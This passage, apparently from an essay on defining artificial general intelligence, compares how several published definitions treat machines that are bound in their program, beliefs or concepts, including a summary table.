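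The standard is also oddly easy to meet in one respect, since a system needs only some chance of solving each problem. A system that flips a coin to decide whether a program is well-behaved has an even chance of being right about any program, so it counts as human-level even though it is not accurate.

### Verdicts by definition

The table shows what each kind of binding implies under each definition. A reasoner bound in its beliefs could not learn a stranger's name or the result of this morning's experiment, because neither follows from its axioms, so most of the definitions would disqualify it. But a fixed program doesn't have to be bound in this way, and language models aren't.

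| Definition | Does being bound in its program disqualify a machine? | In its beliefs? | In its concepts? | Do people qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | no, every machine in the game is | probably, as it can't learn from the conversation | only if the interrogator finds the gap | nearly always |
| Legg and Hutter's score | no | no, but it would probably score low | no, but it could lower the score | there is no pass mark |
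| Chollet's learning efficiency | no | yes, if it can't learn from examples | only for tasks beyond its concepts | yes, over a human range of tasks |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level | no | in practice, yes | no, if they cover most non-physical tasks | hardly anyone alone |
| OpenAI's charter | no | in practice, yes | no, if they cover most paid work | nobody alone |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | no | yes, as it can't store new memories | no, if they match an educated adult's | well-educated adults, by definition |
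| Deutsch's universal explainer | no | yes | yes | yes, according to Deutsch |
| Panigrahy and Sharan's "human-level" | yes, if it is accurate and trusted | yes, if it is accurate and trusted | yes, if it misses a problem that someone has solved | no individual |

The entries under "concepts" assume that the machine has a limited range of concepts, which isn't true of a program that can define new terms in a universal language.
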